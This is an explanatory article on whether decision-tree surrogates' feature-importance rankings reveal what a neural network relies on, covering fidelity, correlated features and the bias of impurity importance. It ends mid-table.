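# Whether tree surrogates' importance rankings report what a neural network relies on

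## What a surrogate's importance ranking is supposed to tell you

A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst trains to imitate a more complicated one and then studies in its place. The complicated model is often a neural network, a program that turns input numbers into a prediction by passing them through layers of weighted sums. Networks can predict very well, but it is hard to tell from their thousands or millions of weights which inputs matter most. To find out, analysts often train a set of decision trees on the network's outputs, use the trees to compute an importance score for each input, and sort the inputs by score. People then read the sorted list as a ranking of how much the network relies on each input.

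A model's inputs are called features. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning documentation gives the example of a model that predicts credit risk from three features, a person's age, account size and account age. Two features are correlated when they tend to move in the same direction, or in opposite directions, across the rows of a data set. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means that either feature can be calculated exactly from the other.

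A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests on features, such as whether income exceeds 30,000. A row of data follows the branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed prediction. The classic algorithm for growing such trees is CART, short for classification and regression tree. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes how CART searches at each node for the feature and cut point that most reduce impurity. Impurity is how mixed the classes are among the rows at that node or, for a numerical target, the variance of the target among those rows.

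A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest grows each tree independently on a random resample of the rows, usually choosing each split from a random subset of the features, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

### Origins

The idea of replacing a network with a tree dates from the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that generates new input rows, obtains the trained network's answer for each, and grows a single decision tree from the answers. Because the network can label as many rows as the algorithm needs, every split used at least 1,000 rows, even deep in the tree, where an ordinary tree would have run short of data. On four data sets, the tree and the network gave the same class for between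 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples, a percentage Craven and Shavlik called fidelity. They capped the trees at 15 internal nodes so that a person could read them from top to bottom. Craven (1996) made TREPAN the main contribution of a doctoral thesis.

About twenty years later, industry guides recommended surrogate trees for commercial models, and attention moved from the tree itself to the importance of its features. *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017), a booklet for an automated modelling product, pairs a single surrogate tree for reading with a surrogate random forest for importance scores. The June 2026 edition still describes both.

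Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, writes that features that appear high and often in a single surrogate tree "are assumed to have high importance" in the target model. Hall tried this rule on simulated data in which four features determine the outcome and eight are noise. The surrogate tree for a gradient boosting model gave prominent positions to the four real features, so the method can work. But Hall warns that few theoretical guarantees connect the tree to the model, and advises analysts always to check the error between them.

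### From network to ranking

Researchers train a surrogate to predict the target network's output, compute an importance measure from the surrogate, and present the result to a reader. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) followed this procedure in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*. They trained six networks to score students' writing, each a version of DeBERTa, a language model that takes the text itself as input. They then described every response by 61 computed features, such as average sentence length and punctuation problems, and trained a random forest of 100 trees to predict the network's score from those features. They did not use human readers' marks at this stage, because a surrogate is always trained to predict the network's output, including its mistakes.

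Next comes the check on fidelity, which for numerical outputs usually means R² on held-out inputs, rows that the analyst kept out of the surrogate's training:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the network's output for row i, ŷᵢ is the surrogate's output for the same row, and ȳ is the network's average output. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always guessing ȳ. Hemenway and Wolfe's forests scored between 0.81 and 0.95.

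A surrogate can be faithful to a network and still predict the real outcome poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs, lower than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear regression on the same data. How much a surrogate's fidelity proves about the network's use of features is a separate question, which depends on how the analyst trained and tested the surrogate.

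After fitting a surrogate, the analyst chooses an importance measure. Impurity importance, also known as Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, adds up the reductions in impurity from a feature's splits during training. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), it is the more common choice for tree models because it comes directly from building them. Permutation importance is the rise in error, or the change in output, after the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the rows. Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. TreeSHAP computes these values exactly for tree ensembles, and the ranking uses their mean absolute value across rows.

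Two variants of permutation importance deal with correlated features. Conditional importance redraws a feature only from values that are plausible given the other features, while grouped importance shuffles a whole set of correlated features together. None of these scores shows whether a higher feature value raises or lowers the prediction.

Hemenway and Wolfe used TreeSHAP, and so does Microsoft's dashboard, which trains a gradient boosting surrogate on an opaque model's predictions. According to the dashboard's documentation, data scientists can interpret the surrogate to draw conclusions about the opaque model, and the uses of interpretability include regulatory audits.

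Product manuals often move from the score to a belief about the network without comment, so this final step is easy to miss. H2O's manual, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, defines global feature importance as an input's contribution to the Driverless AI model's predictions, but then gives a calculation that uses only the surrogate forest's splits. Hemenway and Wolfe are more careful. They write that the Shapley values explain the forest directly, and that the values' relevance to DeBERTa depends on how well the forest reproduces DeBERTa's predictions.

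### A running example

A tiny artificial network makes it possible to check a ranking, because its true scores follow from arithmetic. The network computes

f(x) = x₁ + 0.4·x₃

from three inputs. Each input has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and is standardised, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The input x₂ has no weight in the network at all, but it has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁. The input x₃ is independent of both.

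Reliance is how much the network's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It can be measured by shuffling one feature across the rows, running the model again, and taking the mean squared change in its output. This calculation doesn't require the true outcomes, and it works for both networks and surrogates.

In a linear model, shuffling a feature with weight b replaces its value xⱼ with a value xⱼ′ from another row, so the output changes by b(xⱼ − xⱼ′). The difference between two independent standardised values has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the mean squared change is 2b². The network's true scores are therefore 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 for x₃. A surrogate's ranking should recover these scores, with x₁ far ahead of x₃ and x₂ at zero.

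### Two places where error enters

The surrogate may use different inputs than the network does. It is trained to match the network's outputs, and x₂ is almost as useful for that as x₁. Suppose the surrogate computes 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃. Its scores are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.32. These scores describe the surrogate exactly, but they rank x₂, which the network never uses, level with x₁, the network's main input, and above x₃.

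Mairhöfer and colleagues, who compared 12 methods for interpreting random forests, also warn that a method that closely reproduces a model's predictions may rely on different variables and so mislead about how the model decides. In their classification simulations, picking out the forest's most typical tree best matched the forest's use of variables, but ranking the methods by how well they reproduced predictions did not necessarily identify this method as the best.

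In the essay study, DeBERTa takes text as input, and none of the surrogate's 61 features is an input to it. Some of the features are also calculated from others. "Evidence strength", for example, combines the density of references to textual evidence with a measure of how complete the response is. It can't change while those two stay fixed, so reliance in the strict sense has no meaning for it. A high importance score for evidence strength means that it helps the surrogate reproduce DeBERTa's marks, which is useful to know but is a weaker claim than that DeBERTa relies on it.

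The importance measure may also misdescribe the surrogate, so even a surrogate that used x₁ and x₃ exactly as the network does could receive a misleading ranking. Impurity importance tends to overrate features with many distinct values, and shuffling can force trees to extrapolate to combinations of inputs that are not in the training data.

You can't tell from a ranking alone which of these errors has occurred. Hall, Gill and colleagues trained a model to predict survival among 1,309 Titanic passengers and expected sex, class and age to matter most. The surrogate forest ranked sex, cabin and age highest and class lower. But in a linear surrogate of the same model, sex and class made the largest contributions. They suggest that cabin may carry similar information to class but in finer detail, since first-class passengers slept on the upper decks.

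Cabin could rank highly for several reasons. The target model may depend on it, the forest may have used it as a stand-in for class, or it may have scored highly just because it has so many different labels. The bar chart would look much the same in each case, and only a test on the target model could show whether that model depends on cabin.

### Three questions that people put to one ranking

A ranking can also mislead when every number in it is correct, if the reader has a different question in mind. People use importance scores to find out what a network's output responds to, what unique information a feature adds, or what is associated with the outcome in the data. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant:

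- **Reliance.** The feature is irrelevant if the model's function can be written without it, so that changing the feature never changes the output.
- **Unique information.** The feature is irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome for someone who already has all the other features.
- **Association.** The feature is irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome when taken on its own.

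The running example gives a different order for each. Suppose the network predicts perfectly, so that its output equals the real outcome. The variance of the output is 1 + 0.4² = 1.16. Taken alone, x₁ accounts for 1/1.16 of it and x₂ for 0.95²/1.16. But x₂ predicts most of x₁, so once x₂ is known, x₁ adds only the remaining 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of its own variance.

| Feature | Reliance (mean squared change when shuffled) | Unique information (share of output variance that only this feature supplies) | Association (share of output variance that it accounts for alone) |
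|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 8.4% | 86.2% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0% | 77.8% |
| x₃ | 0.32 | 13.8% | 13.8% |

x₁ ranks first by reliance and x₃ second. x₃ ranks above x₁ by unique information, because x₂ is a good substitute for x₁ and nothing substitutes for x₃. x₂ ranks a close second by association, even though the network doesn't use it. Each column accurately measures a different property that an analyst might report as "feature importance".

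Here, the same feature scores zero on both reliance and unique information. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the zeros match when the outcome is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the features and no feature is fully determined by the rest. The two measures can still order the other features differently. The zeros stop matching if x₂ becomes an exact copy of x₁, because x₁ then has no unique information, while the network's reliance on it stays at 2.

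A model can rely on a feature that, on its own, has no association with the outcome. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when they differ. Neither flip alone is associated with the outcome, but a model must use both to predict it perfectly. They also describe a model that computes x₁ − x₂ when x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the outcome is unrelated noise. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets a permutation importance of 2 although it has no association with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at once.

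The same choice divides researchers who work on Shapley values. Computing a Shapley value requires a rule for handling the features treated as unknown. The interventional version sets a feature's value without regard to the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as measuring how the prediction would change if the feature were forced to a baseline value. The conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature is observed, which lets correlated features share credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that returns x₁ and ignores a correlated feature, x₂. The interventional value of x₂ is zero, but the conditional version can give x₂ credit solely because of the correlation.

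Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because, they argue, the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version evaluates the model at points where real data never fall. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. They found that one version worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

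The question is what the network relies on, so the ranking in the running example should be judged against the reliance values 2, 0 and 0.32. The objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland still matters for a surrogate. The network's formula determines the output when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, but a surrogate trained on ordinary data has very few such rows to learn from.

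## Training the surrogate and checking its match to the network

An analyst builds and checks a surrogate in five steps: choose the input rows, record the network's output for each one, decide which features the surrogate may use, fit the tree ensemble, and measure how closely its outputs match the network's on held-out rows. The last step reveals a poor match, but a surrogate can match the network closely while using features the network doesn't rely on.

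### Choosing the rows

The easiest rows to use are those the analyst already has, often the network's own training data. They represent the cases the network usually handles, but they also carry all the correlations in the data. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1 in only about 0.16% of rows, so the surrogate has very little evidence about which of the two changes the network's output.

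A network returns an output for any row, even an invented one, so the analyst can create more informative rows. For TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik added rows to the training data, drawing each feature's value separately from that feature's own distribution. Each new row only had to satisfy the splits leading to the node under construction. Separate draws remove the correlations between features. In the running example, they would make x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 1 in about 48% of rows.

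Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, described the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and drew new rows from that mixture. Features are independent within each cluster, so the new rows reproduce correlations between features only through the positions of the clusters. Their algorithm draws extra rows for whichever leaf it is about to split. In one comparison on 12 problems, five of which involved neural networks, the resulting trees matched the original model better than ordinary CART trees did on every problem. For a network that predicts student grades, the extracted tree's mean squared error against the network's output was 4.27, compared with 5.10 for CART. These were single trees, but a forest can also learn from extra rows.

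An outside auditor may be unable to query the model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) studied this situation, in which the auditor has only a file of people's features, the scores the model gave them and what later happened to them. The auditor then has to accept whatever correlations the file contains.

### Recording outputs and choosing features

When a network produces a numerical score, the analyst should record the score itself, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close a case was to the threshold. The score's scale can also matter. Tan and colleagues found that a Chicago Police risk score had little relation to real outcomes below about 350, but that the relation was much steeper above that. They transformed the score before fitting the surrogate so that they could compare the surrogate with a second model trained on the real outcomes.

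The choice of features affects the ranking more directly, since a feature the analyst leaves out can't appear in it. Tan and colleagues included features that the original model might not use, such as race and sex, to see whether the surrogate would give them any weight. Their surrogate is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, and each curve is fitted with an ensemble of short trees.

They tested this approach on two models whose inputs they knew. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Using data on 126,457 stops, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to every other feature. The other model was the Chicago Police score. The data contained 16 features, and the department said its model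 used eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to only those eight. The unused features helped predict the real outcomes, so a lack of information in them does not explain why the surrogate gave them no weight.

These encouraging results show that a surrogate can separate used from unused features. But the weapon formula is very simple, and the Chicago score may be simple too, since even a linear surrogate matched it fairly well. Separating the features would also be harder if an unused one were almost a copy of a used one.

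A surrogate can also lack a feature that the original model uses. Tan and colleagues examined COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, using data that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida county. All of their surrogates, including a random forest, had a typical error of about 2 points or more on COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so having too few people in the data was probably not the main problem.

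They also devised a test for missing features. If the data lack a feature that both influences the score and predicts the outcome, the surrogate and a model trained on the real outcomes should make their largest errors on the same people. The two sets of errors had a small positive correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and almost none for the other three models in the study. This suggests that the ProPublica data lack something that COMPAS uses. A ranking from those data could attribute a missing feature's importance to available features correlated with it.

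### Fitting the ensemble and measuring fidelity

The analyst next sets the number of trees and their maximum depth. Deeper trees can follow the network more closely, but they can also memorise individual training rows. Fidelity measured on the training rows would then be too high, so the analyst holds out some rows to measure it. Ideally the network should not have trained on the held-out rows either, because its outputs may behave differently on rows it has partly memorised.

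Hall recommends cross-validation, which means fitting the surrogate several times and holding out a different part of the data each time. A large gap between the errors on training and held-out rows suggests that the surrogate is unstable.

### The essay-scoring study

Hemenway and Wolfe tested each explanation's fidelity first and looked at feature importance only afterwards. They used between 12,683 and 12,970 student responses to each of three writing prompts. Human raters scored each response on two traits, Expression (development, organisation and style) and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). Each of the six DeBERTa networks scored one trait for one prompt. The networks agreed well with the human scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

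One of the 61 features, response completeness, increases with the number of sentences up to a maximum at five. Cohesion strength combines the number of sentences with the vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences. The grammar measures are much cruder and rely on a few rules, such as a check for certain subject-verb agreement errors.

Hemenway and Wolfe compared four ways of predicting DeBERTa's scores from these features. Three condensed the features into a few summary scores, then fitted a linear regression. The fourth gave all 61 features to the random forest, whose trees had a maximum depth of 10.

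| Method | How it represents the features | R² across the six networks | Responses used to calculate R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven groups | Averages within six groups chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 | Same responses as in fitting |
| Clusters | Averages within three to ten groups of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | Same responses as in fitting |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight underlying dimensions estimated from the data | 0.43–0.86 | Same responses as in fitting |
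| Random forest | All 61 features separately | 0.81–0.95 | Held-out 20% |

The forest had the highest R² for all six networks, even though it was the only method tested on new responses. The comparison doesn't show why, because the forest can represent curves and interactions between features and also keeps details that the other methods lose when they combine features.

They then ranked the features by their mean absolute TreeSHAP values on the held-out responses. Cohesion strength ranked first for all six networks, and response completeness was consistently near the top. For each prompt, the Expression and Conventions rankings shared between 15 and 18 of their top 20 features. The differences were mostly of degree, with vocabulary more important for Expression, and clause length, readability and control of sentence structure more important for Conventions.

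Finally, Hemenway and Wolfe compared the rankings with the scoring rubrics, the written criteria for each trait. One researcher had listed which features matched each part of a rubric. For each network, Hemenway and Wolfe took the 15 highest-ranked features and calculated what share of those features' total importance belonged to features on the list. The share was 90–95% for Expression but only 12–18% for Conventions.

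Hemenway and Wolfe don't conclude that the Conventions networks reward the wrong qualities. The networks may respond to general signs of good writing, but the grammar features may also be too crude, or the researcher's list may be incomplete. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The list has a large effect on the result, because features such as cohesion strength count towards the Expression rubric but appear to fall outside the Conventions one. When such a feature tops both rankings, it therefore raises the percentage for Expression and lowers the one for Conventions.

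They also warn that the feature set contains correlated and derived variables. A combined feature redistributes information that its components already contain, so the SHAP values are not a unique causal breakdown of DeBERTa's scores. A low SHAP value also does not show that DeBERTa ignores a quality of writing, because the 61 features may not include a good measure of that quality.

The top-ranked feature, cohesion strength, depends on the number of sentences, as does response completeness. If DeBERTa gave longer responses higher scores regardless of cohesion, cohesion strength could still rank highly because it partly measures length. A held-out R² of 0.95 would not rule this out.

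### How a faithful surrogate can swap two features

The running example makes it possible to calculate how much fidelity a surrogate loses when it uses the wrong feature. Suppose the network gives x₁ a weight of b and the surrogate gives that weight to x₂ instead. Their outputs then differ by b(x₁ − x₂). Both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, so the variance of x₁ − x₂ is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). The mean squared error is therefore

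2b²(1 − ρ)

If only part of the weight moves, b stands for that part. With a correlation of 0.95, moving the full weight of 1 gives an error of 0.1, and moving half of it gives 0.025. The network's output has a variance of 1.16, so R² is 1 − 0.1/1.16 = 0.914 when the full weight moves and 1 − 0.025/1.16 = 0.978 when half of it does.

| Surrogate | R² against the network | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on x₃ |
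|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 0.4·x₃ (identical to the network) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 0.978 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 0.914 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 |
| x₁ | 0.862 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate in the third row ranks x₂ first and gives x₁ a score of zero, the reverse of the truth, yet its R² of 0.914 is well within the range that Hemenway and Wolfe reported for their forests. The surrogate in the last row misses x₃ entirely but is right about x₁ and x₂, and its R² is lower. An analyst choosing between the two by fidelity would pick the one that swaps x₁ and x₂.

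If two features are perfectly correlated, a swap costs nothing. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while omitting the only feature that the original model uses. They also built a practical example from records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. The original model, a set of if-then rules, used race and gender but not whether the defendant had previously been in jail or failed to appear in court. They then fitted three surrogates to it, each with a different list of permitted features:

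- With none of these four features, the surrogate agreed with the model on 97.3% of held-out cases.
- With all four features available, agreement was 98.9%.
- With the two criminal-history features but without race and gender, agreement was 98.2%.

The third surrogate has higher fidelity than the first, even though it wrongly shows the model using criminal history and not race. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed it to mislead, and such an explanation could deceive an auditor. But an analyst could produce a similar one by accident, for example by removing race from the surrogate's features out of caution.

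These examples prove that a misleading surrogate can have high fidelity, but not that ordinary training will produce one. In the running example, a linear surrogate fitted by least squares would recover the network's exact weights from a modest number of rows, because the output contains no noise and any misplaced weight adds error. A random forest is less likely to do so. It approximates a straight line with steps, and at some splits the random subset of features excludes x₁, so the forest uses x₂, the next best choice. A second forest fitted to the same data may divide importance between the features differently.

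### What high fidelity does guarantee

Fidelity still limits how wrong the surrogate can be about importance, and the limit is tighter when correlations are low. In the running example, a linear surrogate that makes x₁ and x₂ equally important has an error of at least 0.5(1 − ρ), which it reaches by moving half the weight from x₁ to x₂. Any linear surrogate with a smaller error must rank x₁ above x₂, so the R² needed to guarantee that ranking depends on the correlation ρ.

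| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | R² above which every linear surrogate ranks x₁ over x₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.569 |
| 0.5 | 0.784 |
| 0.95 | 0.978 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 |

Therefore, no single value of R² is high enough for every data set. An R² of 0.9 is enough to determine which of x₁ and x₂ ranks higher when their correlation is 0.5, but not when it is 0.95.

Fidelity is more informative about the two correlated features taken together. Let d₁ and d₂ be the errors in the surrogate's weights for x₁ and x₂. Their contribution to the mean squared error is

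½(1 + ρ)(d₁ + d₂)² + ½(1 − ρ)(d₁ − d₂)²

With a correlation of 0.95, the multipliers are 0.975 and 0.025, so an error in the total weight adds 39 times as much to the mean squared error as an equally large error in the difference between the weights. Suppose R² is 0.95, which allows a mean squared error of 0.058. The total weight on x₁ and x₂ is 1 in the network, and in the surrogate it must lie between 0.76 and 1.24. The difference between the two weights is also 1 in the network, but in the surrogate it can range from −0.52 to 2.52. The surrogate is therefore good evidence that the pair matters, but it is a poor guide to which of the two features is responsible.

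*Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) derives a more general result for linear models that predict an outcome almost equally well. The importance scores such models can have depend only on the variances and covariances of the features and the outcome. If the features are uncorrelated, each score lies within a fixed distance of its value in the best model. If they are correlated, one feature may be important only in models where another is not.

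Tree ensembles aren't linear, so the thresholds in the table don't apply to them, but a looser limit holds for any surrogate when all the features are independent. Shuffling one independent feature produces rows as typical as the originals, so the surrogate's average error stays the same. The typical size of the change in the surrogate's output can then differ from the network's by at most twice the surrogate's typical error. At an R² of 0.95, this guarantees a reliance score of at least 0.87 for x₁ and at most 0.23 for x₂, even in a forest. When features are correlated, shuffling produces unusual rows, and fidelity on ordinary held-out rows no longer limits the surrogate's error on the shuffled rows.

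One response to this uncertainty is to report a range of importance for each feature. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define model class reliance as a feature's lowest and highest importance among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They measure importance as the model's error after scrambling the feature's values, divided by its error before. The wider the range, the more a feature's score can depend on an arbitrary choice among surrogates that predict about equally well.

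Fisher and colleagues applied this method to models that predict COMPAS scores and concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them are probably not the main influences on COMPAS. They assume that at least one of the well-performing models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, but their conclusion is still more cautious than one drawn from a single surrogate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) cites ProPublica's use of a linear model to explain COMPAS as a warning that race can be important in an explanation model without being important in the original.

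### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the task

The linear surrogate in Eshbaugh's insurance experiment matched its network closely but predicted the actual medical costs less accurately, with an R² of 0.67 compared with the network's 0.87. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate failed to copy was important for predicting costs.

In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x·sin(x) with added noise. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98, but the linear surrogate's R² was about −0.01 against both the network and the data. In this case the fidelity check worked as intended, because it showed that a straight line could not describe the network.

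These experiments concern the gap between the network and the task, and don't test whether a surrogate uses the same features as the network. Checking a surrogate against the original labels doesn't validate its ranking, because a surrogate can predict the real outcome badly and still rank the network's features correctly, or predict it well and rank them incorrectly. In the running example, if the network's output equals the real outcome, the surrogate x₂ + 0.4·x₃ predicts that outcome with an R² of 0.914 while relying on the wrong feature.

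### Measuring fidelity on unusual rows

The swapped surrogate does well because x₁ and x₂ almost always move together in the test data. For a more demanding test, the analyst can break this link by shuffling x₂ across the held-out rows, then run the network and each surrogate on the new rows and recalculate R². The surrogate that splits the weight equally falls from 0.978 to 0.569. The one that swaps the features falls from 0.914 to −0.724, much worse than always guessing the average. The surrogate that uses only x₁ stays at 0.862, now the best score of the three.

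Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give the general argument in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. For each row, they consider the surrogate's largest error under small changes to a few features. If this error averages at most ε across rows, then changing any one feature within the permitted limits produces responses in the surrogate and the original model that differ by at most 2ε on average. This is because the surrogate can be wrong by ε before the change and by another ε after it. Ordinary fidelity covers only the error before the change, so it provides no such guarantee.

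They also use this idea in training, with an algorithm that searches for the changes that cause the worst mismatch and fits the surrogate to reduce it. On health, criminal justice and education data, the resulting explanations matched the original model at least as well as those from standard methods on the original group of people, and held up better on a different group. The surrogates were linear models and sets of rules, so the experiments don't show how well the approach would work for a forest.

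Fidelity can also vary between parts of the data, even without any artificial rows. Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear surrogate on California homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution. Fidelity was about 0.65 for other homes in that range and for the top 10%, but only 0.289 for the bottom 10%. An average over all homes would have hidden the poor match in low-income areas, which might matter most to an auditor looking for unfair treatment.

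*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. It reports fidelity both on rows spread evenly over the input space and on test rows from the real data. An analyst who wants a feature ranking could do the same, with shuffled rows in place of evenly spread ones. If fidelity is high on real rows but low on shuffled ones, the surrogate has probably substituted correlated features for each other, or it may extrapolate badly.

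The second test has drawbacks. A surrogate of limited size that must match the network on strange rows may match it less well on real ones, and some strange rows, such as a ten-year-old with thirty years of work experience, are of no practical interest. Lakkaraju and colleagues deal with this by allowing only small changes to a few features.

The test also requires access to the network, which rules it out for COMPAS, and a way to change one feature at a time. Hemenway and Wolfe had the network but could not change a text's cohesion strength on its own. To test whether DeBERTa rewards cohesion or just length, a researcher would have to rewrite the responses, for example by adding sentences that share few words with their neighbours, and run the network again.

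## Reading impurity importance when features differ in their number of values

The quickest way to get a ranking from a surrogate that matches the network well is to read off the impurity importance that the software recorded while growing the trees. This measure favours features with many distinct values. In an ordinary random forest, this bias can rank a useless feature above a useful one. The bias is probably smaller in a surrogate, because a network's outputs usually contain no random noise, but some bias can remain.

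### Calculating the importance of one split

In a single tree, the impurity importance of feature j is

Importance(j) = Σ (Nₜ / N) · Δₜ

The sum covers every node t that splits on feature j. Nₜ is the number of rows that reach the node, N is the number of rows in the tree's training data, and Δₜ is the drop in impurity at the node:

Δₜ = Vₜ − (N_L / Nₜ)·V_L − (N_R / Nₜ)·V_R

Here V is the variance of the target at the node, and L and R mark the node's left and right branches. When the target is a class, most software replaces the variance with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A forest's score for a feature is the average over its trees.

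Suppose six rows reach a node, and the network's outputs for them are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 4.67. A split on age sends the first three rows left and the other three right. The variance within each branch is 0.67, so the split lowers the variance by 4. If the tree has 60 training rows, this node holds a tenth of them, and the split adds 0.4 to the importance of age.

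The drop also equals (N_L·N_R / Nₜ²) times the squared difference between the two branch averages. In the example, that is ¼ × 4² = 4. A squared difference can't be negative, so a split on a useless feature raises that feature's score whenever the branch averages differ, and no later split can lower it.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, showed that the impurity importances of all the features in a single tree sum to the target's variance minus the tree's mean squared error on its training rows. Dividing this sum by the variance gives the training R². In a surrogate tree, this R² is the fidelity on the training rows, so impurity importance divides that fidelity among the features.

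Scornet also proved that this division is correct when the features are independent, their effects are additive, and the leaves still hold many rows. Each feature's importance then approaches the variance of its own term. In the running example without x₂, the scores would be 1 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₃, half their reliance values of 2 and 0.32, so the ranking would be right. The many-values bias comes from limited data and small leaves.

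### Why features with more values win by chance

At each node, CART chooses the best of all the available splits. A binary feature offers only one split, while an unordered feature with k categories offers 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1. Each category can go left or right, which gives 2ᵏ arrangements, but swapping left and right produces the same split, and each side must have at least one category.

| Number of categories | Possible two-way splits |
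|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 511 |
| 20 | 524,287 |

A numerical feature with n different values has n − 1 possible splits. Even if the feature is unrelated to the target, each split produces some chance difference between the branch averages, and the largest of many such differences tends to be bigger than a single one.

The advantage is much smaller than the table suggests, because most of the splits overlap. Suppose the target is pure noise with variance σ² and a node holds N rows. Splitting on a binary feature lowers the variance by σ²/N on average. With k equally common categories, chance differences between the category averages account for (k − 1)σ²/N of the variance on average. The best two-way split separates the high averages from the low ones, which lowers the variance by roughly 64% of that amount when k is large. A useless feature with 20 categories therefore gets about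 12 times as much importance from one split as a useless binary feature.

According to Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, R's randomForest package searches every possible grouping of a feature's categories. Scikit-learn, the most widely used Python library for tree models, required analysts to recode the categories first, either as numbers or as separate yes-or-no columns. Recoding doesn't remove the problem. When Zhou and Hooker used yes-or-no columns and added up the scores of each feature's columns, features with more categories still scored higher.

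### The experiment that established the bias

The best-known demonstration is *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007). They simulated data sets of 120 rows with a binary outcome and five independent features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features affected the outcome in the "null case", and only the binary feature did in the "power case". They ran each simulation 1,000 times.

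They compared two kinds of forest. The standard one, randomForest, uses CART trees. The other, cforest, first chooses a feature with a statistical test that accounts for its number of categories, then looks for the best split on that feature. They grew both kinds on bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement, and on subsamples of 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement.

In the null case, every feature should have scored the same, but the standard forest split more often on features with more categories. Its Gini importance was even more biased, strongly favouring the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the power case, the binary feature's average Gini importance was only slightly higher than when it had no effect, so the measure failed to identify it. This happened even at the strongest effect tested, where the probability of the outcome was 30% for one value of the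 feature and 70% for the other.

Permutation importance, by contrast, averaged close to zero for every useless feature, as it should, but its spread across the 1,000 runs grew with the feature's number of categories. The trees split on many-valued features more often and closer to the root, so shuffling such a feature changed the predictions for more rows, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse.

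*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) cites this study, among others, for observing that the bias doesn't affect permutation importance. This is true on average, but an analyst usually has only one data set, and in a single run a useless feature with 20 categories can rank first. The next table gives the share of runs in which the informative binary feature had the highest permutation importance. A random guess among the five features would be right 20% of the time.

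| Forest | Sampling | 45% vs 55% | 40% vs 60% | 35% vs 65% | 30% vs 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
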